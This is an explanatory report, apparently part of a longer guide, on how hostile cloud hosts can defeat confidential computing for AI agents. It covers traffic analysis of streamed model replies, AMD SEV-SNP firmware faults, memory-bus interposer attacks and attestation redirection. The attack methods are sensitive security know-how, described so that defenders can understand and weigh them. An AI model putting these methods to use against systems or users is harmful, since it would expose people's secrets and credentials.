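McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences for streamed replies. The table shows the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini, on which the defences worked unusually badly.

| Defence | Score without and with it | Cost | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each token | 97.5 and 92.9 per cent | More data | Timing and approximate total length |
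| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2 and 94.8 per cent | Delay | Size and timing of each batch |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1 and 93.3 per cent | Two to three times the traffic | Part of the size and timing pattern |

These improvements are small, but even a small rise in false alarms matters a great deal when the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably makes the current attack impractical, though a better classifier could change that. For most of the other models they tested, batches of five removed most of the risk.

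Batching makes early tokens wait for later ones. If a model produces a token every 20 milliseconds, the first token in a batch of five waits 80 milliseconds and the average token waits 40. In a batch of 50, the first waits almost a second. A person watching the screen might find that annoying, but an agent that needs the whole reply before it can act isn't slowed down, so its developer can turn streaming off. The host then sees only the reply's total size and how long it took.

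Padding adds a little delay because there is more data to send, but it adds much more delay if it has to hide how long a task takes. If a search takes 2 seconds and a booking takes 30, the agent must stretch every search to 30 seconds to make the two look alike.

None of this hides the destinations. To hide them, the agent can send its messages through a relay run by someone other than the host, so the host sees only the relay's address. The relay then learns the destinations unless the agent uses a chain of relays, such as the Tor network. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* notes that even with Tor, the pattern of traffic can reveal which site someone visits. Using a relay also makes each message travel further, and a host that wants to isolate the agent needs to block only one address.

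Combining a relay with a fixed schedule would hide much more. Suppose the health agent and the relay exchange 16 kilobytes every 10 seconds in each direction, and fill the messages with random data when they have nothing to send. The host sees the same stream day and night, about 140 megabytes a day each way. The agent waits an average of 5 seconds to contact the clinic, and another 10 each for the pharmacy and the insurer, because each step depends on the previous reply. Keeping an illness private is worth an extra 25 seconds. But a 1.6-megabyte web page would take about 17 minutes to arrive, so the scheme suits short requests and not browsing. It also fails if the host can tell from page faults that the agent has just run the code for contacting the clinic.

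## What happens when the processor's firmware or microcode is wrong?

The attacks on tokenizers and streamed replies work even on hardware that behaves as intended. A fault in the hardware or its firmware is more serious because it can let the host read the agent's memory, change it, or forge the proof of what is running. In 2026, researchers published at least seven such faults in AMD's SEV-SNP, all of which a hostile host can exploit without attaching a device to the memory bus.

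### The layers under an agent

The purchasing agent's CVM depends on six layers of software and hardware, and the host has some influence over most of them.

| Layer | What it does | Who supplies it | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest kernel | Runs the agent | The agent's user or developer | Replace it before launch, which changes the measurement |
| Platform firmware (BIOS or UEFI) | Prepares memory and devices when the server starts | The server's maker, using some AMD code | Replace it |
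| Secure processor's firmware | Sets up CVMs and signs attestation reports | AMD | Choose which signed version to load |
| Secure processor's boot ROM | Loads and checks that firmware | AMD, permanently in the chip | Nothing |
| Microcode | Controls how the processor carries out some instructions | AMD | Choose which signed version to load |
| Processor logic | Executes the instructions | AMD | Change many of its settings |

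AMD does not trust the platform firmware. As Schlüter, Wech and Shinde explain in *FABRICKED* (2026), its design relies only on the hardware, the microcode, the secure processor's firmware and the user's own image. But the platform firmware runs before any CVM exists and configures parts of the chip that the protection depends on. AMD relies on the secure processor to check those settings. Intel instead supplies signed, trusted software for each type of motherboard to do the sensitive part of this configuration.

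The agent cannot independently check any of these layers. It can request a report from the secure processor, but the report will be wrong if the host has misled the secure processor. The agent can also run its own tests, but they run on the same processor, and a host that only reads memory changes nothing that a test could detect. The user's laptop cannot independently check the layers either, because all its evidence about the machine comes from the secure processor.

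### A switch that moves the guest's stack

A program stores temporary values, and the addresses it returns to after each subroutine, in an area of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer marks the program's current position in the stack. AMD's processors have a circuit called the stack engine that speeds up changes to this pointer. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented control bit that turns the stack engine off.

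The problem arises because a processor core can run two threads at once, a feature called simultaneous multithreading or hyperthreading. By changing a setting on one thread, the hypervisor could alter the registers of a CVM running on the other, which should not be possible. By timing the change, it could shift the guest's stack pointer by a chosen amount, up to 640 bytes at a time. The guest then used the wrong values or returned to the wrong place in its code, although the host had neither read nor written its memory.

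Zhang and colleagues used the fault to log in without a password and to get administrator rights through sudo. The sudo attack worked in 16 of 20 attempts on an EPYC server processor, each within 8 seconds, and no attempt crashed the guest. Another attack took over the kernel in all 10 attempts, but they ran it on a laptop chip that does not support SEV, so it is weaker evidence about real CVMs. A similar shift might make the purchasing agent's spending check return the wrong answer.

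The team also recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature. Fast RSA software calculates a signature in two halves, one for each of the key's secret prime numbers. If exactly one half is wrong, anyone who has the result and the public key can work out the primes. A program can reduce this risk by checking each signature with the public key before releasing it, though a host with this much control might disrupt the check too.

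AMD's bulletin on StackWarp, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, attributes the fault to inadequate access controls and rates its severity 3.2 out of 10 ("low") on one version of the industry's scale and 4.6 ("medium") on a newer one. AMD assumed that an attacker needs high privileges, which lowers the scores, and that no confidential data leaks. But SEV-SNP is meant to resist privileged attackers, and the researchers extracted a private key. An operator who installs patches in order of severity may install this one late.

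*StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), a press release from the researchers' institute, advises operators to turn off hyperthreading for the most sensitive CVMs until they have installed the fix. AMD has also announced a mode that keeps the core's other thread idle while a CVM runs and records this in the attestation report. The main Linux hypervisor did not support the mode, so Zhang and colleagues could not test it. They found no comparable effect on the one Intel TDX processor they examined.

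### A start-up that only appears to succeed

SEV-SNP's table of page owners is initially blank. The secure processor fills it in when SEV-SNP starts, including the entries that stop the hypervisor from changing the table itself. If this step fails unnoticed, the later protections can't be relied on, because they depend on the table.

*RMPocalypse* (2025), by Schlüter and Shinde of ETH Zurich, exploited a gap during this step in which the hypervisor could still write to the table. A single write was enough to undermine the guarantees. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that AMD had released fixes.

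Fabricked, an attack from the same group, keeps the secure processor's writes from reaching the table. The parts of an AMD chip exchange data over an internal network called Infinity Fabric, which uses routing rules to decide whether a request goes to memory or to a device. The secure processor sets the rules for memory, and the untrusted platform firmware sets those for devices. According to AMD's documentation, only the memory rules should govern requests to memory. Schlüter and colleagues found that the device rules took precedence, so malicious platform firmware could divert the secure processor's writes. Much of the table stayed blank, yet the platform reported a successful start. The host could then read and write a CVM's memory and forge its attestation reports.

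Mior exploits a related assumption. The ETH Zurich team behind the attack believes that the secure processor checks its writes by reading the values back. This check is unreliable if the host controls where both the writes and the reads go. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), a page on the team's project site, the attack redirects both to a device that the attacker controls, so the check passes while parts of the real table stay uninitialised.

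The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers read and changed a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports describing a harmless one. If that happened to the purchasing agent, the user's laptop would receive the expected measurement and send the payment credential to the wrong program. Mior needs control of the hypervisor, the platform firmware and a device such as a graphics card. Servers that run AI models usually contain graphics cards already, so the last requirement may be easy to meet.

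The same project has published two more attacks on the secure processor's connections. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) makes the secure processor perform privileged writes for the attacker. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) makes the secure processor and the main cores read different contents from the same memory, which exposes a CVM even though it has passed attestation.

The Mior attack worked on firmware from both before and after the fix for Fabricked. This suggests that letting untrusted firmware configure a trusted component's connections is a wider weakness, and AMD may have to keep fixing individual cases until it changes that arrangement. It is unclear whether Intel's approach is safer. Schlüter and colleagues gave up analysing it because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented, which may partly explain why fewer faults have been published for Intel.

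### Data left in the cache

*SKYFALL*, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, exploits how AMD processors look up recently used data. To save time, the processor predicts where data is in its cache from a short hash of the address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly work with the wrong data before it checks the full address. AMD added defences after similar attacks were disclosed in July 2025, but *SKYFALL* found gaps in them. For example, when a CVM failed to start, the processor left part of its saved state in the cache without the usual clean-up.

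The team recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test CVM. To make the test easier, the team had altered the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, but it says a real host could reach the same moment by single-stepping the guest. If the host copied the purchasing agent's disk and then obtained the key, patching the fault later would not make the copied records secret again, and the user would have to replace every credential stored in them.

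### Proving that a machine is up to date

An attestation report includes a version number for each of three layers that AMD can update: the secure processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. The numbers run from 0 to 255, and AMD raises them as it fixes security faults. The boot ROM has no number because nobody can change it, and the untrusted platform firmware has none either.

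A host running old firmware has an obvious reason to claim a higher number. SEV-SNP's predecessors signed every report with one fixed key, so an attacker who extracted it from old firmware could claim any version. SEV-SNP instead derives a different signing key for each version. It starts from a secret root seed stored in the chip's fuses and applies a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

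value for version v = the seed hashed 255 − v times

Version 10 of the bootloader gets the root seed after it has been hashed 245 times, and version 9 gets it after 246. Version 10 can calculate version 9's value by hashing once more, but version 9 can't reverse the hash to get version 10's. The process repeats for the next layer, starting from the previous layer's result, and the final value determines the signing key. An attacker who breaks version 9 therefore cannot sign reports as version 10 without the root seed.

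Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that seed using only software. They attacked EPYC 7003 (Milan) chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP. A boot ROM flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 let them run their own code on the secure processor with old firmware. The chip prevented that code from reading the seed but did not properly prevent it from changing the fuses, which was enough to recover the seed.

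A host with the seed can sign a report for any firmware version and any measurement. The host could claim to have every patch while running vulnerable firmware, or claim to run the purchasing agent in a CVM when it does not. The signature would match AMD's certificate for that chip, so the user's laptop would accept the report. Some cloud companies sign reports with their own key, but the chip's version-dependent key protects that key during delivery, so signing with the company's key does not prevent the forgery.

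Shen and Qin reported the boot ROM attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. They reported the seed extraction on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that no action was necessary, because the extraction depends on the boot ROM attack, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That reasoning is hard to accept, because version-dependent keys exist to limit what an attacker can do after breaking old firmware, and AMD's remedy for the boot ROM flaw was to let users check the version. Most of the fixes Shen and Qin propose involve the boot ROM or the fuse hardware, so they would help future chips more than existing ones. A user who expects a hostile host would do better to refuse Milan chips altogether.

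Even when a reported version number is genuine, a verifier needs to compare it with the minimum for that chip model. For StackWarp, AMD's minimum microcode number is 222 (hexadecimal DE) on ordinary Milan chips but 71 (hexadecimal 47) on Milan-X. A verifier that required at least 71 from both would accept an ordinary Milan chip at 200, which lacks the fix.

Even a correct version check covers only known faults. On 23 March 2025, the day before AMD learned of StackWarp, a fully updated server would have passed every version check and still been vulnerable to the attack.

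### How long a fault stays open

StackWarp's history gives some idea of how long an agent might run on a faulty platform.

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2025 | Zhang and colleagues report the fault to AMD | 0 |
| 30 June 2025 | AMD gives server makers fixed firmware for its newest affected chips | 98 |
| 14 July 2025 | AMD releases separate microcode for the affected server chips | 112 |
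| 15 December 2025 | AMD releases the last main firmware package for those chips | 266 |
| 15 January 2026 | AMD and the researchers disclose the fault | 297 |
| 27 February 2026 | AMD adds minimum version numbers for attestation to its bulletin | 340 |

For most of the affected chips, there was no fix for the first 112 days after the report. For the next 185 days, operators could install one, but the public did not know why it mattered. A verifier that always required the newest microcode could have refused machines running older versions during those 185 days. One that waited for AMD's list of minimum version numbers would have accepted vulnerable machines until at least 27 February, 340 days after the report. The exposure began before the report, because the chips already had the fault when AMD sold them.

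Installing a fix can take even longer. Debian's *CVE-2025-29943*, a page in the Linux distribution's security tracker, lists the microcode packages in two older releases as vulnerable, alongside a fixed package dated 23 September 2026. An operator who relies on the distribution's packages may therefore have no fix more than a year after AMD released one. Machines running those releases are not necessarily exposed, because a server can also get microcode through its platform firmware.

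A patched machine may still need a restart before a verifier can confirm the fix. For an earlier flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, AMD told operators to update the platform firmware and reboot to enable attestation of the fix. A reboot stops the agent and makes it reload its state from disk, so each security update also gives an attacker a chance to roll back that state.

The other faults have similar gaps between discovery, repair and disclosure.

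| Fault | Affected AMD chips | Disclosure | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Confirmed on Zen 5; fixes also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | April 2026, after a report in August 2025 | Firmware updates |
| Root seed extraction | EPYC 7003 (Milan, which is Zen 3) | May 2026 | None planned |
| Mior | Confirmed on one Zen 5 chip; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | November 2026 | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
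| Skyfall | EPYC server processors | November 2026 | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

The details of Fabricked's reach come from the Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The Hacker News published its account of Mior a month before AMD planned to send the platform firmware to server makers. After AMD sends it, customers still have to wait for their server's maker to turn the firmware into an update and for the operator to install it.

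A rough estimate shows how these delays add up. If faults arrive at a steady rate,

average number open = faults per year × average years each stays open

At seven faults a year, if each took the same 340 days as StackWarp, there would be between six and seven faults at any time that had been reported to AMD but for which it had not yet published the version numbers that verifiers need. About two of these would have no remedy, assuming 112 days before a general fix. StackWarp's timetable may not be typical, and not every fault affects every chip. The estimate also leaves out faults that nobody has reported.

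### What audits and proofs have covered

AMD and Google audited the secure processor's firmware before the first release of SEV-SNP and found several vulnerabilities. According to Shen and Qin, AMD published part of the firmware's source code in 2023, and an outside researcher then found further mistakes, including typing errors and missing checks on inputs. These findings are good evidence that reviewing firmware works, but they also show that one review does not find everything. Reviewing source code also can't reveal a fault in a circuit elsewhere on the chip.

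Formal verification has a similar limit because it checks a model of the design, which can differ from the chip. Weerasena and colleagues proved confidentiality and integrity properties for a model of AMD's specification. StackWarp does not contradict that result, because in the specification a hypervisor can't move a guest's stack pointer. Fabricked is a clearer example because the chip's routing differed from its documentation. A proof based on the documentation would have confirmed that the design was safe and missed the fault in the chip.

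Testing the finished chip can find such differences. Zhang and colleagues discovered StackWarp by changing the processor's writable control bits one register at a time on one thread and looking for unexpected results in a CVM on the other. A manufacturer could run the same search before selling a chip, and it would already know what every bit does. However, the search misses flaws that appear only with instructions or settings it doesn't test. The team also set aside changes that only crashed the machine, although a crash would stop an agent running on it.

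### The defenders' case

Supporters of confidential computing can point out that researchers found all these faults and told AMD about them before making them public. AMD has released or scheduled fixes for most of them. The researchers ran the published demonstrations in laboratories, on their own machines.

The attacker must also control at least the hypervisor, so a criminal who merely rents a virtual machine on the same server can't use these attacks. Fabricked and Mior also need malicious platform firmware. The Mior paper notes that its attack gives the host nothing new against ordinary virtual machines, which already have to trust the host. A CVM with a serious fault is therefore usually no worse than an ordinary virtual machine, unless its user has entrusted it with secrets they would otherwise have kept on their own machines.

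This defence is strongest against an intruder or a single dishonest employee, who may be able to take over a hypervisor but not replace a server's firmware and restart it without colleagues noticing. It is much weaker against the server's owner, whom the purchasing agent's user distrusts. The owner can replace the firmware, restart the machine at will and postpone a security update for as long as verifiers still accept the old version.

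## What do physical access and redirected connections do to attestation?

Whoever owns a server can open it and reach the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and its memory modules. Everything the agent keeps in memory crosses these wires in encrypted form. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and the processor. The attacks work because designers left out two protections so that server TEEs could encrypt large amounts of memory. Each attack undermined attestation on at least one platform without breaking the encryption algorithm.

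### What large memories gave up

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, which means that

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

where E is the encryption function. Nothing else goes into the calculation, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps a note at one address of whether its user has approved an order (real ciphertexts are longer than these):

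1. The agent writes "no", and the memory holds 7C.
2. The agent writes "yes", and the memory holds E1.
3. The agent writes "no" again, and the memory holds 7C again.
4. The attacker puts E1 back, and the agent reads "yes".

The repeated 7C leaks confidential information. An observer without the key can see that the note has returned to its first value, and if they know the first value, they also know the third. Restoring E1 violates freshness. E1 is a genuine ciphertext for that address, so it decrypts normally, and the processor has no record to show that it is out of date.

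SEV-SNP's table of page owners stops the hypervisor from restoring E1. But the table applies only to requests that pass through the processor, and an interposer acts on the memory after the processor has handled them.

The processor could fix both problems by giving each piece of memory a version number that rises with every write, and including that number in the encryption. Repeated data would then look different each time, and old ciphertext would fail a check. But one terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion 64-byte lines, and an 8-byte version number for each would take up 128 gigabytes, far too much to store inside the processor. The numbers would have to go in the same memory, where an attacker could restore an old number along with the old data. The processor would therefore also need checks on the numbers, checks on those checks, and so on up to a single value inside the chip.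 If each check covers eight items, 512 megabytes of memory needs 8 levels of checks and one terabyte needs 12, so each memory access may require several more accesses.

Intel's SGX for personal computers had protection of this kind. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel dropped it on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. An agent's developer would probably have made the same choice, because a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes before it processes any input.

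### Four attacks in a year

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could learn an enclave's memory access patterns by spying on the memory bus, where addresses travel unencrypted. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment for spying on the bus at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues call that figure a vast overestimate, and the newer attacks cost much less.

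| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | Memory | Platforms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and changing SGX memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of an Intel attestation key, and of a signing key inside an AMD guest |
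| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Control of protected memory and false attestation on TDX; less on SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exploits the missing freshness protection. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can capture encrypted data and put it back later. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts and begins redirecting protected addresses only afterward, according to a statement from the researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025). Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, says the attack lets an attacker read and write any SGX enclave's memory in plaintext and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

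WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observes memory traffic without altering it. It exploits deterministic encryption by building what Intel calls a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext, which works for data with few possible values. Signing software often chooses from a small table of precomputed numbers, and its choices depend on the secret key. Constant-time code hides which table entry the software reads, but the software must still store that entry's value in memory. An attacker who finds the encrypted value in the dictionary can identify the entry and so learn part of the key. The WireTap team extracted the key that SGX machines use for attestation. In comments to The Hacker News (2025), the team described the two September attacks as complementary, with WireTap aimed mainly at confidentiality and Battering RAM at integrity.

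Both September attacks worked only on DDR4, an older generation of memory, but TEE.fail followed a month later and works on DDR5, which newer servers use. Researchers at the same two universities built the DDR5 interposer from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must also control the operating system kernel, which the server's owner already does.

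TEE.fail also got around Ciphertext Hiding on AMD's Zen 5 chips. This defence stops a hostile hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory, but the interposer reads it from the wires. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract a signing key from OpenSSL's constant-time code inside a CVM. The purchasing agent might sign its payment orders with such code. They do not report extracting the key that an AMD chip uses to sign attestation reports, so the damage to attestation is clearer for Intel.

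DDRop goes further than TEE.fail because it changes what the processor reads. Its interposer makes the memory discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the old contents stay in place. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If an attacker stops someone from adding a line, the reader cannot tell that it is missing.

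The results on Intel TDX depend on which memory protection the operator has turned on. TDX encrypts the tables that map a guest's addresses to physical memory, and Intel's security module clears each new table before use. DDRop prevents that clearing, so entries the attacker prepared earlier remain in the table. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address.

In TDX's default mode, the attacker can use this to corrupt the control data of a victim's virtual machine. The attacker cannot choose what the corrupted data decrypts to, but each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of turning on the bit that permits debugging, so it takes two attempts on average. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original control data. The victim's machine keeps running without detecting the attack, and its attestation looks the same as before.

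TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode attaches a check to each piece of data and blocks tampering between virtual machines that have different keys, but it doesn't stop an attacker from tampering with their own virtual machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues launched a virtual machine with a back door and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The security module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack works with or without cryptographic integrity, so a user who insists on that mode still can't trust the measurement.

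SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited. An SEV-SNP guest can continue running with stale memory, but De Meulemeester and colleagues claim the forged measurement only for TDX. This is a weak reason to prefer AMD, since the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks succeeded against SEV-SNP.

If the interposer drops the write that updates the purchasing agent's spending total, the agent later reads the stale total and can overspend. The effect is the same as rolling back saved state, but no restart is needed, so a counter that the agent checks only at start-up would not reveal it. The attacker would have to drop the right write at the right moment, and nobody has published such an attack on an agent.

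### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked memory

An attacker who reads an agent's memory gets that agent's secrets, but one who steals an attestation key can expose agents that have never run on the attacked server.

On Intel's platforms, a chain of signatures links each quote to Intel's root certificate. Intel certifies a key for each processor. A small enclave written by Intel holds that key and uses it to certify a second key, which signs the quotes. SGX and TDX both rely on this enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted the processor's key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With it, they could certify their own signing keys and produce quotes with any contents.

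For the purchasing agent, the consequence might look like this:

1. The host uses an interposer on one server, once, and copies the processor's key.
2. On an ordinary computer with no TEE, the host runs a modified agent that records every secret it receives.
3. The host writes a quote that contains the expected measurement and a fingerprint of the modified agent's connection key, and signs it.
4. The user's laptop traces the signatures to Intel, finds the right measurement and a current version, and sends the payment credential.

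Every check on the laptop works as designed. The user can send a fresh random number to rule out an old quote, but the host can include that number in its quote. A reproducible build of the agent doesn't help the user either, because the measurement in the quote no longer has any connection to the running program.

Stealing the key can affect far more agents than reading a server's memory. If 50 agents share a server, reading its memory exposes at most those 50. With the key, the host can deceive the user of any agent whose connection it can intercept, for as long as verifiers accept that processor. The host can also sell copies of the key to people who have never had physical access to a server. Intel could withdraw the processor's certificate, but only after someone found out which processor's key had been stolen. Verifiers that shared records might notice the same processor identity in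 several places at once, though a careful thief would use the key sparingly to avoid detection.

Fabricked and the theft of an AMD chip's root seed also let a host forge reports, but both depended on faults in the chip or its firmware. The interposer attacks need physical access but no such fault, so they work even on a fully updated machine.

TEE.fail also affects confidential GPUs. A GPU can prove that it is a genuine NVIDIA device in confidential mode, but the user also needs to know that it is the one attached to the agent's CVM. The software in the CVM normally establishes that link, but if the CVM's quote is forged, the user can't trust that software. Chuang and colleagues took an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They tested this on a programming notebook host and a language model front end, both built with dstack, a kit from Phala Network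 for running software in TDX. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. An agent's user could therefore see valid evidence for the processor and the GPU while the model's working context was exposed on an ordinary machine.

The same team examined BuilderNet, a system that uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars each month. A malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of users' orders without detection. The host in the trading agent example had less power than this, since they could see only when an order left and had to guess its contents.

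A third case involved a master key rather than attestation keys. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, kept the same master key in the enclaves of all its validators, the machines that run the network. The team extracted a node's own key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which gave access to all of the network's private data. Copies of an agent that share a payment key have the same weakness.

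### Verifying one machine and encrypting to another

A host can also deceive a user with a genuine report from a genuine TEE if the user's connection ends somewhere other than that TEE. Sardar and colleagues described this kind of redirection in their 2026 work on attested TLS, which combines remote attestation with the usual protocol for encrypted connections.

Suppose the host runs the real purchasing agent in a CVM, machine A, and its own program on machine B. The user's laptop connects to B and sends a random number. B passes the number to A, receives a valid report that contains it, and passes the report to the laptop. The laptop has verified A, but its encrypted connection is to B, so it sends the payment credential to B. The random number proves that A produced the report recently, but not that A is at the other end of the connection.

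The remedy is to tie the report to the connection, and how well that works depends on what the agent puts in the report.

| What the report contains | What the host needs to redirect the user |
|---|---|
| Only the user's random number | A running copy of the agent that will answer with a report |
| A fingerprint of the agent's long-term connection key | The matching private key, plus a report that contains the fingerprint |
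| A value derived from the secrets of this particular connection | A way to make the agent report on a connection that is not its own, or a stolen attestation key |

A fingerprint of a long-term key stops the simple relay because B cannot complete the connection without A's private key. But if that key leaks even once, B can use it with a genuine report. The risk is higher if the developer gives every copy of the agent the same key, since a leak from one machine then affects them all. Sending a new random number each time does not help, because the real agent on A is still running and will supply a fresh report for the same key.

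A value derived from the connection's own secrets is stronger. The laptop and B calculate one value for their connection, while A and B calculate another for theirs, so the value in A's report does not match the laptop's. This works only if the agent's measured code takes the value directly from its own connection. If the code accepted a value from any requester and placed it in a report, B could supply the value from its connection with the laptop.

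One kind of redirection still works when the report is correctly bound to the connection. Suppose the user expects to reach a server at a company they trust, but the host sends the connection to another server that runs the same agent and has an interposer in it. The software, the measurement and the connection are all genuine. A host that controls the network can send many users to this one machine, so it does not have to open every server in the building. To prevent this, the user's laptop must also check that the server is a physical machine it accepts, which an ordinary check of measurement and version does not do.

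### Outside the threat model

AMD and Intel consider these attacks outside the scope of what their products protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) acknowledges that TEE.fail extends the earlier work to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but still considers such attacks out of scope. SC Media reports that both companies said the same of DDRop.

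The chip-makers' position is consistent with what they published beforehand. It is also practical, because a chip-maker cannot supervise a server after selling it, and nobody can guarantee resistance to every physical attack. AMD does sometimes fix what it has excluded. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, for which AMD released firmware in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. Memory encryption is harder to repair because it is built into the processor's circuits. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that no microcode update can change it on current chips.

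Critics reply that many customers buy the technology for the very case that the exclusion removes. Chuang and colleagues point out that vendors design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator to guard the hardware, while many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. In these networks, the person with physical access may be an anonymous stranger with a financial reason to attack.

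Even in a well-run data centre, the risks extend beyond the operator's management. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians and contractors with access to the racks, tampering while equipment is in transit, and orders from law enforcement or governments. KU Leuven (2025) also mentions maintenance staff and state surveillance. DDRop needs only one short visit, after which the attacker can do everything through software.

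The falling cost weakens the vendors' case further. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks not worth carrying out, but the parts for DDRop cost 159 dollars, less than a sixth of the purchasing agent's 1,000-dollar limit. That price assumes a batch of ten and leaves out labour and research, but the team has released the board designs, the firmware and, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the attack code, so the next attacker doesn't have to repeat the research. An owner who hosts hundreds of agents would recover the expense quickly. The vendors are right about what they promised, but a user who distrusts the server's owner should take the exclusion to mean that the product is unsuitable for them.

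### Answers that bring the operator back

Since the weakness depends on who has physical access to the machine, one response is to prove where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes assurance that CVMs run in a data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that TEE deployments seem to have moved towards such checks since TEE.fail.

Response time alone can't prove a machine's location precisely enough. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond shows only that whoever answered is within about 100 kilometres. An attacker with a copy of the machine's key could answer from anywhere in that area, such as a warehouse across the road from the guarded hall. In practice, therefore, somebody has to vouch for the location, and the obvious candidate is the company that runs the data centre.

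This again requires trust in an operator, but not always the same one. Suppose a start-up runs the purchasing agent on servers it rents from a large cloud company. The user might distrust the start-up, which controls the software, but trust the cloud company to keep the start-up's staff away from the racks. Proof that the agent runs in the cloud company's data centre would be useful to that user, but not to one who suspects the cloud company, because the proof relies on that company's own assurance.

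A stricter version is a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. The verifier reads the chip's identity from the report and refuses any chip not on the list. Keys stolen from unlisted machines then become useless, as does redirection to an unlisted server. But a key stolen from a listed machine still works until someone removes that machine from the list, and an insider could fit an interposer to a listed machine after its inspection. The user has to trust both the data centre's operator and whoever compiles the list. A short list is easier to check but leaves fewer alternatives if a host refuses to run the agent.

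Checking the memory when the server starts would not require trust in the operator, but it misses changes made later. BadRAM, an earlier attack by the team behind Battering RAM, also made two addresses lead to the same memory, and vendors responded with firmware checks. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the summary of a talk on both attacks, explains that creating the overlap while the server is running defeats those checks. Repeating them later would make the attacker's task harder, but an interposer that can switch its behaviour on can also switch it off during a check. Earlier DDR5 devices slowed the memory bus, which someone might have noticed, whereas DDRop runs at full speed.

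Better cryptography is the only proposal that does not depend on the operator. TDX's cryptographic integrity is a partial step, but its check still accepts old data from the same virtual machine, as DDRop's forged measurement shows. A complete design would need version numbers protected by a value inside the chip. These numbers would also stop ciphertexts from repeating, which would block the ciphertext dictionaries that WireTap and TEE.fail rely on. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for large memories needs more research, and any resulting design will arrive only with new processors. It would still leave memory addresses visible on the bus, as they were in 2020, and the user would still have to trust the manufacturer.

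Until such processors exist, a verifier can limit who has physical access to the agent but cannot make that access harmless. The purchasing agent's user distrusts the server's owner, so the best use of a location check for them is to reject that server and choose one whose owner they are willing to trust.
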